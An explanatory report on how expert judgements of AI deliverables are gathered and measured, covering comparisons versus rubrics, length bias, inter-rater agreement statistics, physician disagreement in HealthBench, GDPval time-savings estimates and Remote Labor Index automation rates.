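The solution is L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about 66% of the advantage over chance is associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with any share from 44% to 94%.

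This result weakens the case for comparisons. With length balanced, the model implies that lawyers would have chosen the better version 57% of the time, not far above the 54% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the follow-up covered only some of the pairs and the lawyers didn't score the lengthened versions against rubrics. The result also doesn't prove that the lawyers were misled by length. A longer memo may deal with more of the client's problem, and writing to a word count may have changed the lower-level versions in other ways. In the original data, a larger difference in length did not make lawyers more likely to choose the longer version.

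The prompts also made all six qualities rise and fall together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but badly reasoned. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience seem to have agreed least with the intended order, following it in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric judgements. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the work Claude produced as "excellent" may have differed a little from what a senior partner would call excellent.

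### Length and layout in other studies

Other studies also link people's preferences to length and formatting. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge text, human annotators comparing responses for relevance chose the longer one 85.6% of the time in Hindi, the language in which they favoured length most. *SurveyLens* (2026), a study of AI-written literature surveys, attributes experts' choices about content partly to section titles and headings. The most worrying result is from *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), where the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on the safety-critical parts of a rubric.

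Rubrics reward length too, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but the effect can be small. In *ProfBench*, a test of AI on professional reports, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) changed GPT-5's verbosity setting and had an automatic grader apply the rubrics. Reports about 31% shorter than usual scored 3.0 points lower out of 100, and reports about 32% longer scored 1.1 points higher. Deductions can limit this effect. A tax rubric in PRBench, for instance, can take points off for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

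### The case for rubrics

A developer who learns that a model wins 40% of its comparisons knows that it needs work, but not what kind. Rubric scores can show where the model is weak. Akyürek and colleagues sort their criteria into categories such as legal accuracy, handling of uncertainty and disclosure of risks. GPT-5 led on accuracy in both law and finance, while Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was well ahead in disclosing risks in legal answers. On a group of criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

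Rubrics are also easier to audit. A client who disputes Memo A's 81% can look at the table, see that the recommendation decided the result, and argue that it shouldn't have. With a vote, the client can only ask the lawyers to explain their choices. In BankerToolBench, bankers reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make a deliverable unacceptable to a client.

The third advantage of a rubric is that it can be reused. An evaluator can score next year's model on the same scale without a second deliverable for comparison. Someone less senior, or a program, may be able to do the scoring, and developers can also use the scores as a training signal. Comparisons need new votes for every new model. They also always produce a winner, even if both memos are wrong about the cap, and neither the votes nor a Bradley–Terry score would show the error.

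A long rubric may also track overall quality better than the legal ones did. The rubrics in BankerToolBench average 150 criteria, and most have more than 100. Bankers rated AI deliverables on a scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is" without using the rubrics, and Lau and colleagues found a cut-off in the rubric scores that closely matched those ratings. This was probably an easier test than the legal one, because work by different models varies more than three versions of a memo by the same model.

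### How professionals write criteria

For ProfBench, 38 people with doctorates, MBAs or comparable experience wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They based each task on something they might ask a junior colleague to do, wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it, and marked three AI reports against those criteria. They could not use language models at any stage. They justified each criterion in writing and gave it one of four levels of importance, from "additional" to "critical". Reviewers flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, so the full set took roughly 800 to 1,600 hours of skilled work before anyone tests a new model.

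One finance task is to write an investment memo on a body that raises money on the capital markets for vaccination. One criterion is that the memo must state that breaching the body's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, so the grader only has to check whether that statement is there. When two more experts in the same field re-marked 1,127 such items, the chance-corrected agreement was 0.912, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

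The criteria are clear, but they cover only part of what experts notice. In ProfBench, 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34.1% concern finding the right information, and only 3.0% concern style. GDPval's graders could give style more weight, so the two kinds of study would measure somewhat different things even if they used the same reports.

PRBench is larger. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, 19,356 in total. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They followed five rules:

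- A criterion must be correct and precise.
- The criteria together must cover everything a perfect answer needs, without counting anything twice.
- Each criterion must test one thing only.
- Most readers must be able to agree on whether an answer meets it.
- It must contain all the information needed to apply it.

To set a weight, the writer first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Choosing the level first makes it less likely that one writer will give a 6 where another would give a 9.

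These rules are hard to follow. One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without having to sell any. The rubric gives 10 points for stating the formula for the liquidity ratio and another 10 for naming all four steps on a list. The second criterion arguably tests four things at once, and an answer that names three of the steps and a sound alternative to the fourth gets none of those 10 points. The more precisely an expert writes down what a good answer contains, the more the rubric rewards answers that resemble the expert's own.

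Other experts checked the finished criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. But experts who approve the listed criteria may not notice that one is missing. Yang and colleagues argue that legal work has qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgement, that experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to list in advance. An expert could agree with every line of the memo rubric, for example, without noticing that it has no line for putting the answer first.

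### Choosing a procedure, or combining them

Comparisons suit an evaluator who wants to know which of several AI systems does the best work overall, has enough judges to pool their votes, and can't easily define good work in advance. Given what happened to the legal memos, the evaluator should also report how long the deliverables were and check whether the ranking holds when lengths are similar. A rubric is better if the work must contain certain things to be acceptable, such as a filing deadline or a warning about a drug interaction, or if developers need to know what to fix. Yang and colleagues similarly see comparisons as a promising option for legal evaluations like theirs and would keep rubrics for cases where the evaluator needs to diagnose problems.

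Many evaluations need both. AA-Briefcase, a test built around long office projects, uses a rubric to check whether the model did the task correctly. Artificial Analysis then has graders compare two models' submissions on two questions: which is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and which looks more professional. It combines the three results into one rating. This split is sensible because a checklist suits facts better than polish. But asking which submission is more thorough may well favour the longer one, and the combined rating doesn't show which of the three results changed.

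Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another combination, with experts using the rubric to inform their comparison instead of to produce a score. A lawyer would first check both memos for the correct answer, the deadline and any invented cases, and then say which memo is better. The lawyer could still decide that an early answer outweighs a missing deadline. The checks ought to make it harder for a long but careless memo to win on appearance, but would also use up some of the time that comparisons save.

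Some evidence from automatic judges of computer code suggests that how criteria are applied matters. In *CriterAlign* (2026), judges that applied criteria to each output separately predicted people's preferences about 47–50% of the time, while judges that applied criteria to both outputs side by side did so 61.8% of the time. That was only 1.4 points better than a judge with no criteria, so most of the gain seems to have come from judging the two outputs together.

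## How far do experts agree with one another?

Two of the three lawyers chose Memo A, but only one of the three possible pairs, Lawyers 1 and 2, gave the same verdict, so the agreement rate is 33%. Disagreement like this limits how well any automatic grader can do. The same verdicts can show good agreement on one measure and close to random agreement on another.

### How to measure agreement

The *agreement rate* is the simplest measure:

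agreement rate = pairs of verdicts that match / all pairs of verdicts on the same item

Patwardhan and colleagues adapted it for GDPval to allow for ties. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders' scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Matching verdicts therefore score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5.

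Neither version allows for luck. Suppose two lawyers each check the same 100 memos for invented court cases:

| | Lawyer 2 finds one | Lawyer 2 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 finds one | 2 | 8 |
| Lawyer 1 finds none | 8 | 82 |

They agree on 84 memos. But each of them says "none" 90 times, and if they had handed out those verdicts at random they would still have agreed on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

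κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. For the memos, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. The low value is fair because the purpose of the check was to find invented cases, and the lawyers hardly ever found the same one.

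*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same item, and D_e is the average difference between any two scores drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For categories, the difference is 0 or 1, while for ordered scores a wide gap can count for more than a narrow one. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. For the memos, alpha is 0.12. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

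*Macro F1* is more common in machine learning. For each category,

F1 = 2 × (items both raters put in the category) / (items rater 1 put there + items rater 2 put there)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the categories. The lawyers score 4/20 = 0.20 for "invented case" and 164/180 = 0.91 for "none", so their macro F1 is 0.56. Rare categories count as much as common ones, which is useful if the rare category is the important one. But random verdicts would have scored 0.50 here, so 0.56 is much worse than it looks.

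Some measures of agreement give high figures because of how they are defined. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.34. If three people guessed at random among four options, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time, and with only two options, at least two would always agree. Alpha is therefore a better guide to whether one expert could replace another.

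### What 71% agreement means in GDPval

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time on average. How much of that could be luck depends on how often they chose each verdict. As an illustration, assume that they preferred the model's deliverable in 35% of judgements, called a tie in 12% and preferred the human's in 53%. Two graders guessing at those rates would get:

- full credit for matching verdicts: 0.35² + 0.12² + 0.53² = 0.418
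- half credit for a tie against a preference: 0.5 × 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106
- expected agreement: about 0.52

On these assumed shares, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.708 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523), or about 0.39. This means the experts' agreement was about two fifths of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not use the standard coefficients, on the grounds that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable to ordinal scores. That is a reasonable objection to basic kappa, which treats a tie against a win as a complete disagreement, but not to alpha, which accepts ordered scores. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the ordinal version of alpha on ratings of software documentation. With |H₁ − H₂| as the measure of difference, the calculation above is Krippendorff's alpha, apart from a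 small-sample adjustment. Observed disagreement (D_o) is 0.292 and expected disagreement (D_e) is 0.477, which gives 1 − 0.292/0.477 = 0.39.

The uncorrected agreement rate is good enough for comparing an automatic grader with humans on the same outputs, because chance affects both figures similarly, but it is a poor basis for comparing how much graders agree about different models. Graders agreed most about the weaker models, and Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' outputs being easier to tell from human work. But lopsided results also raise chance agreement. If a model won 10% of its comparisons, tied 5% and lost 85%, two graders guessing at those rates would agree 78% of the time.

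However, individual graders may be better than an agreement rate of 71% suggests. Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently reaches the *consensus judgement*, the verdict of a large panel of qualified experts, 82% of the time. Two graders then agree when both reach it or both miss it, which happens about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70).

An average can also hide a lot of variation between items. A study by He and colleagues looked at 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to code, which six volunteers had rated from 0 to 4. On how well the message explained the reason for the change, all six gave the same score to 21% of the messages, but the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on nearly half. Anyone using such ratings needs to know which items are contested, which one coefficient for the whole set doesn't show.

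### Where physicians disagree

The largest study of where expert disagreement comes from is medical. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing AI models. The physicians read a model's response and decided whether it met a given criterion, such as one about seeking more context. They disagreed on 22.5% of the response-criterion pairs.

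The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them would have agreed by chance in about 65% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement is about 0.36, assuming that every case had exactly two graders, as 94% did. That figure is close to the illustrative one for GDPval, although the tasks have little in common. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked what accounts for the variation in the yes/no verdicts:

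| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Neither | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is small because few of them were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion had more influence than the physician on whether a response passed, but it accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed.

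The remaining 81.8% must include real differences between good and bad responses, on which the physicians agreed, as well as disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas describe all of it as noise, either *pattern noise*, which comes from a physician's individual reactions to particular cases, or *occasion noise*, which is the variation in what the same physician would say on another day. But their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so it can't separate real differences from noise. Two graders of the same case differed about 22% of the time, which puts the variance within cases at 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or 61%. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points, and real differences between responses account for about 23.

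No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgement from one occasion to the next. It could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of those with atypical cells.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and split over borderline ones. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for responses that passed more than 94% of the time and 38.5% for those that passed less than half the time. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because both rates come from the same votes. The pattern remained when each case's own votes were left out of the pass rate, but it explained only 3% of the variance.

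Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations by type of uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% for cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with none, though the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. Physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good response should say so, but when the patient's age is missing, one physician may picture a child and another an adult.

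Missing context explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict contested cases from features such as length and wording. Given one contested and one uncontested case, their best model of this kind picked out the contested one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Mistakes and differences of professional opinion

Lawyer 3 preferred Memo B because Memo A leaves out the notice deadline. All three lawyers can have read everything correctly and still disagree about whether that omission matters more than an early answer. If Lawyer 3 had instead preferred Memo B because of a belief that Memo A misstates the cap, and the contract showed that it doesn't, that would have been a mistake, and pointing to the clause should settle the matter.

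Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found differences of this second sort among three psychiatrists. Each used eight five-point scales to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The researchers calculated the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single rater, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Their ratings differed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on responses about attention-deficit disorder.

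The experts agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limitations clear. One psychiatrist gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, and later explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When this colleague gave a response a 4, the stricter psychiatrist nearly always gave it a 2.

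Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, others scored low. More likely, the raters used different parts of the scale. Alpha falls below zero when two scores for the same response differ more, on average, than two scores drawn from the pool of all scores. Scores for the same response always come from different raters, while scores drawn from the pool sometimes come from the same rater and are then close together. Asking raters which of two responses is better would remove a constant gap in strictness, since a strict rater is equally strict with both, but not differences in what raters think matters.

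Individual physicians probably made less difference in HealthBench largely because of the questions they were asked. Deciding whether a response meets a specific criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than rating how good its boundaries are from 1 to 5. With only three psychiatrists, one person's unusual standard could also dominate the results. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished, so they may have described their judgements as more principled than they were.

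Agreement among financial experts varies greatly with the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated AI analyses of financial reports, and alpha was near zero. They agreed somewhat more on relevance and factual accuracy than on clarity and completeness. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), by contrast, graders applied a detailed rubric and their scores correlated at 0.986. Correlation is an easier test, because two graders' scores can correlate perfectly even if one always gives ten points fewer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the *FrontierFinance* graders differed from the lead expert, it was usually over whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, which is much closer to professional taste, and rarely over the numbers.

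What counts as a "correct" answer depends on why the experts disagree. If someone has made a mistake, there is a correct answer, and the evaluator should find it and overrule whoever missed it, even if that is the majority. For example, if one lawyer out of three checks the law reports and finds that a cited case doesn't exist, the evaluator should treat the citation as false even if the other two accepted it.

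If the experts have different but defensible standards, the "correct" verdict is only the one that most members of this panel preferred. An AI system's answer can then be marked wrong even though some qualified professionals agree with it. Averaging the scores doesn't help much, because if one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. The evaluator should report how the votes split and say whose standard the final label follows. A developer can also train a grader on the split.

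When two raters disagree, an evaluator can often tell whether one has made a mistake or they hold different standards by asking for their reasons and showing each the evidence behind the other's verdict. A rater who has made a mistake will usually correct it. Repeating some items later also helps. A rater who changes sides without new information probably had no firm standard on that item. If raters split the same way on item after item, they probably do have firm standards.

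### What more raters buy

Psychologists have had a formula for the value of additional raters since 1910. Suppose that a share r of the variance in one rater's scores reflects what raters have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is individual to the rater. Averaging k raters leaves the common part unchanged and divides the individual part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

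The right-hand side is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. Reliability here is the correlation one would expect between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size. Its square root is the expected correlation with the consensus judgement. Starting from the illustrative 0.39 for GDPval, and treating it as if it were r, the formula gives:

| Raters per deliverable | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the consensus judgement |
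|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Adding two raters to the first raises reliability by 0.27, but adding six more raises it by only 0.19. At GDPval's average pace, nine raters would need about 16 hours combined to grade a single deliverable. For estimating a model's overall win rate, that time is better used to grade more tasks. Panels are worthwhile when the verdict on one particular deliverable matters, such as when it will be used to test a grader.

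Averaging a panel's ratings can't produce reliable scores on a question that experts barely agree on. The psychiatrists' average over all three raters had a reliability of 0.556 on their best scale and 0.223 on the scale about the AI's limitations. In a larger example, from *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session. On four of the five scales, the published reliability was 0.20–0.26 for a single rater and 0.79–0.84 for the average. The figures for the average are too high for panels of that size. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.67–0.78 for 8 to 10 raters and reaches the published values only at about 15, and the study cautions that its figures are descriptive. On the fifth scale, reliability was 0.03 for a single rater and only 0.30 for the published average. The simulated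 clients had shown little resistance or ambivalence, so the experts had few chances to observe the skill they were rating.

The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If a third of lawyers prefer completeness and the rest prefer brevity, a panel of 90 will measure that split precisely but won't show which side is right. And if the evaluator recruits all 90 from one firm with a house style, they may agree closely and still not represent the profession.

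### Training, adjudication and clearer tasks

Training can greatly improve agreement among raters who would otherwise use an instrument differently. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that the intraclass correlation among people scoring teaching by junior doctors was 0.04 before training and 0.64 after it. Other results are less encouraging. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes an experiment in which a training video made no difference to eight surgeons who scored knot-tying with a checklist. The untrained surgeons already had a reliability of 0.80, which left little room for improvement. In another experiment, surgeons matched an expert consensus 88% of the time after a long course and 80% after a short one, a difference that could be due to chance.

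The three psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes on the scales, practised on examples and discussed their discrepancies before they began. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, and warn that long discussion may only teach raters to conform. That is a real risk, though their study didn't test longer training. Legal experts who attended a training session for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which covers whether AI systems comply with regulation, reached an alpha of 0.651, far better than the psychiatrists' figures but just short of the conventional minimum.

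*Adjudication* means that someone reviews the contested items and settles them. It works best when the disagreement comes from a mistake. In one example from *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a medical expert who had found no error in a text changed their verdict after reading other people's comments. In another, the medical expert and a fact checker still disagreed at the end. If an adjudicator has to give such an item a single label anyway, the adjudicator's own opinion replaces the other two.

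Recording why the raters disagreed makes adjudication more informative. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist settled the answers where they differed. The haematologist marked some disagreements as errors or omissions that wouldn't alter a clinical decision, and others as different conclusions that would lead to different care. These categories describe how much a disagreement matters, so they don't fully separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Overlooking a relapse, for example, is a mistake with serious consequences. An evaluator can still use the categories to decide which disagreements deserve a specialist's time.

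Clearer tasks are the most attractive remedy, because they prevent disagreement before anyone pays for grading. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested this with crowd workers who compared two AI answers to a vague question. Some workers also saw follow-up questions and answers that specified what the user wanted. Agreement among these workers was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher, and up to 9 points higher when the AI had seen the same context. Only the largest of these gains was statistically significant, and the workers weren't professionals. The direction of the effect is consistent with the finding about missing context in HealthBench. Clarification would help less in GDPval, since most of its tasks were already clear.

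The question raters are asked can be as unclear as the task. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had experts try out a draft rubric on sample conversations, then revised it where the experts disagreed or found it ambiguous. Such a trial costs little compared with a full study, and an evaluator can use it to learn which criteria need rewording and which ones experts will still dispute however clearly they are worded.

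When experts judge an answer in smaller parts, they agree more about some qualities and less about others. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. Chance-corrected agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but needs the rest of the answer to see whether the sentence is relevant.

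The gain on correctness may be partly due to the measure. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessers choose every category equally often. The two lawyers who checked memos for invented cases would score 0.68 on it, compared with 0.11 on Cohen's kappa. If most of the sentences were correct, physicians could agree often without reliably spotting the same errors. Rating each sentence also took about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239, although rating only three sentences gave similar results to rating six.

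## Does a good rating mean that the output is useful at work?

Two of the three lawyers chose Memo A, but the manufacturer could still lose money by relying on it. The memo omits the deadline for giving notice of a late delivery, and the claim may lapse if nobody gives notice in time. The lawyers only had to say which memo was better, and the manufacturer would have had the same problem even if all three had chosen Memo A.

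### Four things an expert may be judging

An expert who calls a deliverable good may mean that it is *better than a colleague's work*, *acceptable to a client*, *quick to repair* or *safe to rely on*. Suppose another lawyer at the firm has also written a memo for the manufacturer, without AI. It puts the answer first, recommends a change of wording and mentions the deadline. The two AI memos might then fare like this:

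| | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the colleague's? | No | No |
| Acceptable to the client? | Yes | Perhaps not, because it doesn't say what to do |
| Quick to repair? | One sentence, once somebody has noticed the gap | About twenty minutes |
| Safe to rely on? | No | Safer, if the client reads to the end |

The client would probably accept Memo A, the more dangerous memo, because someone who doesn't know the contract well wouldn't notice the missing deadline. Memo A is also harder to repair than it looks, because the lawyer has to go back to the contract to discover that a sentence is missing, while anyone who reads Memo B can see that it makes no recommendation.

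The comparison with a colleague depends on who the colleague is. The same two AI memos would have won if the other lawyer had misread the cap.

### What a win rate is worth in time

GDPval's win rate compares a model with a colleague. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what it would mean for an expert's working day. They imagined an expert who gives the task to a model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

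expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. The win rate, w, is how often experts rated the model's deliverable better than the human one, so by this definition ties don't count. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, which makes M about 4.5 minutes. With its win rate of 39.0%, the expected time is

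4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves 44 minutes per task, a 1.12-fold gain in speed. The method saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R, so w has to exceed 113.5/404, or about 28%. With a weaker model, the expert would have done better to start work straight away:

| Model | Win rate | Speed gain, ignoring review | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
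| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model that won every comparison would give only a 3.6-fold gain (404/113.5), because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. If that model also worked instantly, the gain would rise to 3.7-fold. Once win rates are high, nearly all further savings must come from faster checking.

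The figures for repeated attempts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is optimistic, since a model that can't handle a certain kind of drawing will probably fail on it again. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at checking.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The formula assumes that the expert discards an unsatisfactory deliverable and starts again, but many people would fix it instead. If repairs took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's gain would be 1.7-fold. Even a model that never won a comparison would then save time, because the total would be about 316 minutes (113.5 + 202) rather than 404. How easily an expert can repair the output may therefore matter more than how often it wins, but GDPval didn't measure repair time.

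Calculating the gain from averages overstates it. GDPval's win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the expert has to redo long tasks most often. For example, if half the tasks took 120 minutes with a win rate of 50%, and half took 688 minutes with a win rate of 28%, the averages would still be 404 minutes and 39%. But the expected time spent redoing work would rise from 246 to 278 minutes, and the gain would fall from 1.12-fold to 1.03-fold.

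The way the estimate treats review time could make the gain look too large or too small. GDPval's graders could compare the model's deliverable with a human's, but a lawyer who checks an AI memo at work usually has nothing to compare it with and may need longer to notice what is missing. The estimate also leaves out the time firms spend reviewing human work. If that also took 109 minutes per deliverable, the gain with GPT-5 would be about 1.2-fold.

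The estimate also assumes that the request is already fully written. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts by removing details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The model had particular trouble working out the context. The researchers ran this test on an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

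At work, someone has to write down the details that the short prompts left out so that the model has them. An expert who does the task personally can keep most of them in mind. Spending 45 minutes writing them down would cancel the 44-minute saving.

### How bad were the losing outputs?

A slightly weaker memo and a disastrous one count as the same loss in a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts in the occupation how serious the failures were in GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's.

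| Second expert's opinion | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong | 3% |
| Bad and not fit for use | 26% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | 48% |
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |

By this second opinion, about 71% of the losing deliverables were usable. At most 61% of GPT-5's deliverables lost, so no more than about 18% of the total were unfit for use. An expert who redid only those would need about 185 minutes per task, a 2.2-fold speedup instead of 1.12-fold. Both calculations use the same model output, but the first requires it to beat a colleague's work and the second only requires it to be good enough to use.

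The 2.2-fold figure is probably too high because the second experts looked only at outputs that had lost. If they had also looked at winning outputs, they would surely have marked some down, since GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time. For the same reason, an evaluator can't simply add the 23% to the win rate.

Catastrophic outputs are rare, but they could cancel out the savings from using GPT-5. They make up at most 1.8% of its deliverables, and the formula assumes that the reviewing expert catches every one. If reviewers missed one in ten, a catastrophic output would get through as often as once in about 550 tasks. At GDPval's median wages, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, or roughly $30,000 over those 550 tasks. A manufacturer could easily lose more than that on one lapsed claim. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.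 Their category is broad, though, and includes insulting a customer as well as giving a wrong diagnosis.

### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built their test around the client's decision. Their team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects include architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

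Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the majority verdict decided. They could judge the AI's work unacceptable to "a reasonable client", acceptable and as good as the professional's at meeting the brief, or acceptable and better overall. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work was judged at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

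Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, compared with 39.0% on GDPval. Both tests compare the model's work with a paid professional's, so the difference probably comes mainly from the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects often need video, audio or 3D models. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

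Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts, compared with 71% in GDPval, but high agreement was likely even by chance because nearly every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved. In addition, none of the three verdicts clearly fits work that a client would accept but that is weaker than the professional's. About half of GPT-5's losing outputs in GDPval were of that kind.

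Automation rates have since risen quickly:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page. Some of the improvement is due to a better setup for the models. In the Center's tests, each model had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the model's drafts, and the model revised them. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

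Those budgets are large next to a $200 job. A client who tries the AI once and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money only if the AI run and the checking together cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. For a $200 project, that limit is about $32 with Fable 5 and $83 with Fable 5.2. For a $633 project, the average price in the collection, the limits are about $100 and $261.

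In the Center for AI Safety's results, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased, whereas in GDPval they fell. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager therefore can't assume that short jobs are safer to give to a model than long ones.

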